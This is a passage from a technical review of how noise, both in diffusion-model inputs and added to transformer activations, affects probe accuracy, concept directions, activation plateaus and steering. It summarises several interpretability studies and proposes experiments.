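Small reconstruction errors can also affect the image. Huang and colleagues replaced PixArt's activations with the reconstructions and measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). FID rose from 7.30 to 7.93 with the plain autoencoder, but only to 7.45 with the adjusted one. Recording when each feature is active would test persistence more directly. It would support a fixed direction if it showed one "happy" feature active at all noise levels, rather than a series of features that replace one another.

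### Why probe accuracy peaks in some studies and rises in others

Several studies have measured how well classifiers read the contents of an image at different noise levels. Their results seem to conflict:

- Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate noise level in U-Nets. Their tests included the small images of CIFAR and TinyImageNet.
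- Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *No Other Representation Component Is Needed*, found that linear probes for ImageNet categories generally became more accurate as noise fell. They tested DiT and SiT, two diffusion transformers.
- Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, in *Revelio*, found both patterns in one model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. On a scale from 0 for a clean image to 1,000 for pure noise, accuracy for pet breeds and aircraft models was highest at 25, the lowest level they tested for accuracy. For the broader categories of Caltech-101, it was highest at an intermediate level.

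The difference within Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that the task is part of the explanation. Noise hides fine details first, and telling two breeds of dog apart depends on those details. A ship and an elephant can be told apart mainly by shape, and a little noise may help by making the network ignore irrelevant details.

Li and colleagues give a mathematical version of this idea. In their simplified model of images, each class varies strongly in its own set of dimensions, with standard deviation 1, and weakly in the others, with standard deviation s. The best possible denoiser must reduce the noise without losing too much of the image. If it knows the class, it multiplies the strong dimensions by a and the weak ones by

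s² / (s² + (1 − a)/a).

With s = 0.2, the denoiser keeps 90 per cent of the strong dimensions and 26 per cent of the weak ones at a = 0.9. At a = 0.5, it keeps 50 per cent of the strong dimensions and 4 per cent of the weak ones. Moderate noise therefore makes the class stand out more from irrelevant detail. With too much noise, the denoiser can no longer distinguish the classes, and accuracy falls.

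These factors could also turn a concept's direction. Suppose a concept shifts one strong dimension and one weak dimension by the same amount, so that its direction in clean images is (1, 1). After denoising, the difference is (0.9, 0.26) at a = 0.9 and (0.5, 0.04) at a = 0.5, which are turns of 29 and 41 degrees from the original. The two dimensions stay fixed, but the network passes on less of the weak one. A concept that involves both shape and texture might turn in this way even if shape and texture each keep their own direction. (In the model that Li and colleagues analyse, all classes have the same mean, so their theory does not itself predict how a difference of means would turn.)

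A study can also miss a peak close to the clean end if its lowest noise level is too high. Besides training classifiers, Kim and colleagues measured how consistently sparse autoencoder features responded to a single class. For pet breeds, consistency peaked at noise level 25 and was slightly lower at 0, so a study that started at 25 would find only a decline as noise increased. For Caltech-101, consistency peaked at 200.

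Noise also affects some models more than others. Between noise levels 25 and 200, accuracy on pet breeds fell from 88.6 to 86.9 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 88.6 to 83.0 per cent at the 14th block of DiT. If noise harms transformer features more, their accuracy may peak at a lower noise level. But the two models were trained on different data, so the architecture may not be the cause of the difference.

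Training also affects how accuracy varies with noise. Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 256 and 32,768 images. Accuracy peaked at intermediate noise when there were enough images, but with few, the model memorized them and accuracy fell steadily as noise increased. A model trained on only 4,096 images went through the same change as training continued. Accuracy that keeps rising down to the lowest noise level can therefore be a sign of memorization, but the task and the range of noise levels can also produce this pattern.

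None of these curves shows whether the direction holds across noise levels, because the researchers trained a new classifier at each level. Kim and colleagues' classifiers also had four convolutional layers, so they could detect patterns that no single direction captures.

### Features without added noise

Researchers normally add noise to an existing image before analysing it with a diffusion model, because the model learned mostly from noisy inputs. They then have to choose a noise level for each task. *CleanDIFT* (2024) avoids this by fine-tuning a copy of the model to extract useful features from clean images. This would remove added noise as a source of error when estimating a concept direction. But the direction would come from the fine-tuned copy, so it would need testing in the original model before anyone used it to steer generation.

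While a diffusion transformer learns to generate images, Jiang and colleagues also train its early layers, given a noisier input, to match later layers given a cleaner one. The later layers belong to a slowly updated copy of the model. In a small SiT, this improved FID from 33.0 to 29.1 when a small trainable network converted the early features before the comparison. Matching the features directly worsened FID to 34.2.

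This fits the view that features at different depths and noise levels correspond only after conversion. But the experiment changed the layer and the noise level together, so it does not show which change made the conversion necessary. Forcing two layers to have identical features could also harm generation simply because the layers perform different functions.

### A test on the image stream

None of these studies compares concept directions in a diffusion transformer's image stream across every pair of noise levels. An experimenter could do so with pairs of images that differ in one concept, adding the same noise to both images. Ten noise levels would give 100 combinations at each block. Estimating each direction separately from each half of the image pairs, as Henry did, would measure the sampling error.

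Experimenters should report the cosines alongside a frozen-probe test, which applies a probe trained at one noise level to activations at all the others, refitting only its threshold. They should compare its accuracy with that of a new probe trained at the level being tested, because even a perfect direction classifies less accurately when examples with and without the concept overlap. If the frozen probe does as well as the new one despite a low cosine, the old direction is still present among new components. If it fails, the experimenters could try a translation map fitted on other concepts, starting with the simple rescaling from *TIDE*.

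Noise and step number normally change together, but an experimenter can separate them by giving the network an input at one noise level with the step number for another. If the direction changed with the step number, the scales and shifts would be the likely cause of the rotation. If it changed with the noise, the cause would be how the network processes the image. The test works best with neighbouring levels, because large mismatches would produce inputs unlike any in training.

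The experimenter should then repeat the measurements during generation, when the concept is in the prompt before it appears in the image. Averages over patches should cover the same region in both images, because a change in the object's size could otherwise be mistaken for a rotation of the direction. To test steering, the experimenter should apply a vector from one noise level at another and compare its effect with that of the second level's own vector. This comparison is informative only at steps where the second level's own vector has an effect.

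## What noise added to activations does to concept directions

Experimenters sometimes add random vectors to a model's activations on purpose, usually as a control for steering. This kind of noise is different from the noise that a diffusion model removes from its input and from the sampling error in an estimated direction. (Some researchers also use the word for irrelevant features in the examples behind a concept vector, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, do.)

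### Random noise in high dimensions

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude. Adding random noise of length 64 to an activation therefore shifts it along any direction chosen in advance by an amount with a standard deviation of only 1, while adding a concept vector of length 64 shifts it by 64 along the concept's direction. In general, noise of length r in d dimensions has a standard deviation of r/√d along each direction.

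A linear probe can therefore tolerate a lot of noise. Suppose activations have length 64 and the concept separates two groups by 10 along its direction, with no other spread. After the noise, normalization scales every activation back to length 64:

| Length of noise | Turn in the activation | Gap after normalization | Noise along the concept direction after normalization | Best accuracy with one threshold |
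|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14° | 9.7 | 0.24 | Nearly 100% |
| 64 | 45° | 7.1 | 0.71 | Nearly 100% |
| 256 | 76° | 2.4 | 0.97 | 89% |
| 640 | 84° | 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% |

Normalization shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't change the accuracy of a probe with a refitted threshold. Adding noise with the same norm as the activation turns the activation by 45 degrees, but the concept stays almost perfectly readable.

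This calculation stops applying once the noise passes through later layers, because their perceptrons respond non-linearly. Suppose 16,000 features each switch on when a reading exceeds 3, and all the readings start at 0. Noise of length 32 gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.5 and switches on almost no features. Noise of length 64 switches on about 22, and noise of length 128 about 1,070. A vector of length 4 along a single feature's direction switches that feature on.

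### Activation plateaus

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested how GPT-2 small responds to noise by rotating the last token's activation just after the first layer. They rotated it in random directions by increasing angles while keeping its length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This plateau did not appear when they started from a random vector instead of an activation produced by real text.

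Noise that rotates an activation by 40 degrees displaces it by about two thirds of its length. If the noise is spread evenly across GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, it moves the activation by only about 2 per cent of its length along a typical direction.

Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the plateaus reflect error correction. A model that uses superposition may need to suppress slight interference between active features, and random noise resembles many instances of that interference. A commenter replied that a working model with linear features and no superposition would also produce these results. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that GPT-2 may just behave oddly on activations that no text produces.

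The tolerance to noise seems to depend on the starting activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features and found that they did not have plateaus like those around real activations.

Plateaus also appear on the path between two real activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts and moved the last token's activation after the first layer from its value in one prompt to its value in the other, in 50 steps. They measured how far the last layer's activation moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the last layer's activation hardly moved at first, jumped sharply partway and then levelled off. For two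 sentences that differed only in whether they contained "mist" or "dust", it changed almost evenly.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models and after more training. Models with random weights showed an almost even change. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the source of the jumps in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus were flatter and the boundary sharper when more layers separated the altered activation from the measurement. Holding every perceptron's output at its average over the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without layer normalization, although that version was fine-tuned from one that had it.

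These results limit the use of derivatives as translation maps. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the perceptrons' derivatives were small on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary. A map built from derivatives at ordinary activations describes small changes within a plateau, so it could seriously underestimate the effect of a steering vector large enough to cross a boundary.

### Whether concept directions have effects at smaller sizes

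If later layers suppress random noise but respond to features, a smaller perturbation should be enough to change the output along a concept direction than along a random one. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel used the direction from one real activation towards another as a rough substitute for a concept direction. Perturbations in these directions changed the output at smaller angles than perturbations towards random activations did.

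Heimersheim later became less confident in this result. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) had found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the choice of random directions could explain much of the difference. They proposed a baseline of random directions that do not depend on the activation being altered. Sparse autoencoder directions had larger or smaller effects than this baseline, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used per token. Directions from autoencoders that used fewer features had larger effects.

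Later experiments tested differences of means directly in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. The researchers estimated three directions, from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female, using 30 matched prompts per group. For ten new prompts, they then rotated the last token's activation at an early layer without changing its length, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer.

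The concept directions had an effect at much smaller angles than the random ones. The baseline was fairly strict, because each random direction was the difference between the activations of two unrelated web texts, which favours directions the model uses. Sparse autoencoder directions mostly behaved like the random ones. Concept directions still differed from random ones when the researchers measured the model's predictions instead, or altered layer 8 of Gemma instead of layer 2. In Qwen3, a rotation of about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80 per cent of the output tokens Mandarin.

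These results are preliminary, and all three concepts can change the next word directly. Switching to Mandarin, for example, changes nearly every prediction. A direction for honesty might represent its concept just as well but have little effect on a prompt such as "The sun rises in the". A small response is therefore weak evidence that a direction does not represent a concept.

### A control with noise of matched length

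In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between concept vectors and noise. They tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect that someone has altered its activations. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether it detected an injected concept. By then, the only trace of the vector was in the attention keys and values stored for the earlier tokens.

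As a control, the researchers replaced each concept vector with Gaussian noise of the same length at each layer. They averaged the results over 16 ways of prompting, nine concepts and ten random seeds. Concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points, and noise raised it by 0.24. With one kind of prompt, noise raised the probability by 10.9 points, but concept vectors raised it by 45.1.

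The noise was probably no weaker in total than the concept vectors. The researchers describe drawing one random direction for each concept and seed and rescaling it to fit each layer. If so, the noise vectors added at the 22 layers all pointed the same way, and their lengths summed. The concept vectors could change direction from layer to layer, which would have made their combined length smaller.

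The control rules out the size of the disturbance as the main cause of the "yes" answers, but it does not show that the injected direction survived in the later layers. Separate evidence suggests that information about the concept survived. When the model had to choose the injected concept from a numbered list, the logit lens at layer 62 identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time with the most successful prompt, but never "cats" or "bread". Later layers could have read this information from a translated direction as easily as from the original one.

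With some prompts, concept vectors also shifted answers to questions unrelated to detection, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", by up to 25.8 points. Part of the vectors' effect on uncertain questions may therefore be a general disturbance that noise does not cause.

### Separating direction from length

Gaussian noise changes an activation's direction more than its length. If an activation has length 20, adding perpendicular noise of length 5 turns it by 14 degrees and makes it 3 per cent longer.

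Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested the two changes separately in Pythia 410M, whose activations typically have lengths of 15 to 25 in the layers they altered. They either rotated an activation h by an angle θ in a random direction or multiplied it by a number a. To make the comparison fair, they chose θ and a so that both changes moved the activation by the same distance D:

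2|h| sin(θ/2) = |a − 1| |h| = D.

They applied these changes to every token at each of layers 8 to 15. They then measured the model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token, and its accuracy at choosing verbs that agree with their subjects. Without these changes, the loss was 4.11 and the accuracy was 89.5 per cent.

| Distance moved | Rise in loss after rotation | Rise in loss after rescaling | Verb accuracy after rotation | Verb accuracy after rescaling |
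|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.76 | 0.70 | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 7.06 | 3.26 | 77.1% | 56.0% |
| 15 | 7.72 | 4.60 | 67.4% | 53.5% |

Rotation raised the loss on general prediction far more than rescaling did, although rescaling harmed verb agreement more. The difference in loss was even larger in Pythia 1.4B. But in TinyLlama, small rescalings raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did.

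Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalization may explain the reversal, since Pythia uses LayerNorm and TinyLlama uses a simpler version, RMSNorm. However, both types cancel any change in the activation's overall length before the next part of the layer uses it, so rescaling matters in both models mainly because it changes the size of the residual stream relative to later updates. With only one RMSNorm model, the comparison also can't separate the effect of normalization from other differences between the models.

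The damage from small rotations seems to conflict with the plateaus in GPT-2 small. Moving an activation of length 20 by a distance of 1 turns it only about 3 degrees. Eight such turns in random directions add up to about 8 degrees if the layers do not change them, well below 40 degrees. However, Vardhan and Teja altered every token and injected new noise at eight layers, whereas Heimersheim and Mendel altered one token at one layer. Errors in many tokens can combine through attention, and replacing the disturbed attention outputs with the original ones recovered 28 per cent of the loss caused by rotation.

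The disturbance also grew as it passed through the network. When each rotation moved the activation by 5, the total displacement was 35.9 by layer 15 and 123.8 by the final layer. Eight perpendicular additions of length 5 would produce a displacement of only about 14, so the layers must have amplified the noise or responded to it with large changes.

A linear probe for parts of speech that used only the direction of the activations was still 79.9 per cent accurate after rotation, compared with 81.6 per cent before. This is expected geometrically, because a random rotation moves activations very little along the few directions the probe uses. The result also shows that a concept can remain readable when noise has badly damaged the model's predictions.

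An activation's direction carries most of the information about other concepts too. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity at the layers of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes performed almost as well when the researchers scaled every activation to length 1, but probes given only the length performed close to chance. The slight lengthening caused by noise should therefore barely reduce how well probes can read a concept.

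The length of activations still mattered for strong steering. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations towards a concept direction until their cosine with it was 0.7. If the length stays constant, the component perpendicular to the concept is then 71 per cent of that length. Making the steered activation 20 per cent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the intended behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

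The researchers suggest that the extra length leaves more room for other information, but lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the concept's share of it. A likelier explanation may be that later updates change the direction of a longer activation less, making it more stable. Steering methods that restore the original length, as *SHIFT* does in FLUX, may therefore behave differently from those that only add a vector.

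### Concepts in pure noise

Noise can also activate concept directions when the input contains no concept. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, gave 1.3 million images of pure Gaussian noise to CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, using only the activations these noise images produced.

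To find out what the features meant, the researchers then ran 50,000 photos through the model and collected the 16 that activated each feature most. For many features, these photos had closely related labels. For some features, adding the feature's direction to the activations for 32 unrelated photos also changed the model's top label for every photo to the feature's label.

This suggests that some concept directions come from the model's weights and do not require a matching input, so a network may write along the same directions for noise and for photos. A response from a probe or autoencoder feature therefore does not prove that the concept was in the input. A monitor could report a concept that the model had imposed on meaningless data.

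The features were less consistent in the middle of the network. When the researchers trained autoencoders with different random seeds and settings, two sets shared 35 per cent of their concepts in the first three layers. The overlap fell to 14 per cent at layers 5 and 6, then rose to 25 per cent in deeper layers. Suresh and colleagues interpret this as a broad search through possible meanings that later narrows. It could also mean that activations in the middle layers are harder to divide into a unique set of features. These percentages compare autoencoders trained on the same layer, so they do not show whether a concept keeps its direction from one layer to the next.

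Scrambling the input also had its largest effect in the middle layers. The researchers shuffled the patches in photos and the words in text, then counted the active features using autoencoders trained on ordinary data. In both CLIP and Pythia 160M, more features became active as the input became more scrambled. If a test for a concept direction uses scrambled inputs as its "without" examples, the difference of means may include these extra features.

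### Measuring the direction after adding noise

These studies measure outputs, distances between activations, or whether a probe can still detect a concept. Any of these can change without a change in the direction of the difference of means, and vice versa. None of the studies adds noise at one layer and compares a concept's direction at later layers with and without the noise.

Noise added to activations, like noise in a diffusion model's input, cancels in the difference of means as long as the layers are linear. If a layer is non-linear, the noise can change the concept's direction. Suppose two neurons each output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and a concept raises the first neuron's input from −2 to 0 and the second's from 1 to 2. Without noise, the concept changes the outputs by (0, 1), because the first neuron outputs 0 in both cases.

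Noise with a standard deviation of 2 sometimes pushes the first reading above zero, more often when the concept is present. The average change in the outputs becomes (0.63, 0.77), a turn of 39 degrees. In a real layer, the residual stream also carries the original difference past the neurons, which would usually make the total turn smaller.

An experimenter could add the same noise to the activations of both inputs in each pair at layer m, then estimate the concept's direction at each later layer n. The angle between this direction and the one estimated without noise would show how far it had turned, subject to the usual split-half check for sampling error. The experimenter could also apply a probe trained without noise. If the probe's accuracy fell but the direction stayed the same, the noise would have spread out the activations within each group without rotating the difference between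 the groups.

Experiments should test noise of several lengths, on both sides of any plateau. They should use both noise spread evenly over all dimensions and noise shaped to match the natural variation of the activations. Evenly spread noise puts much of its length into dimensions that the model rarely uses, so its effects may be a poor guide to those of disturbances that occur in practice.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for diffusion transformers. The closest is the random-vector control that Rulli and colleagues ran in LLaDA, but it measured the model's confidence, which is also a property of the output.

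In an image model, the experimenter could keep the noisy input and the step number fixed and add random vectors to the image stream at a single block. The effect may depend strongly on which block is chosen. Ning and colleagues found that shallow layers reduce the share of variation that comes from input noise, so the shallow layers after the first block might also remove noise added there. Noise added near the output would pass through fewer layers that could remove it. But the random vectors may differ greatly from the activations that a noisy image produces, so the layers may not remove them.
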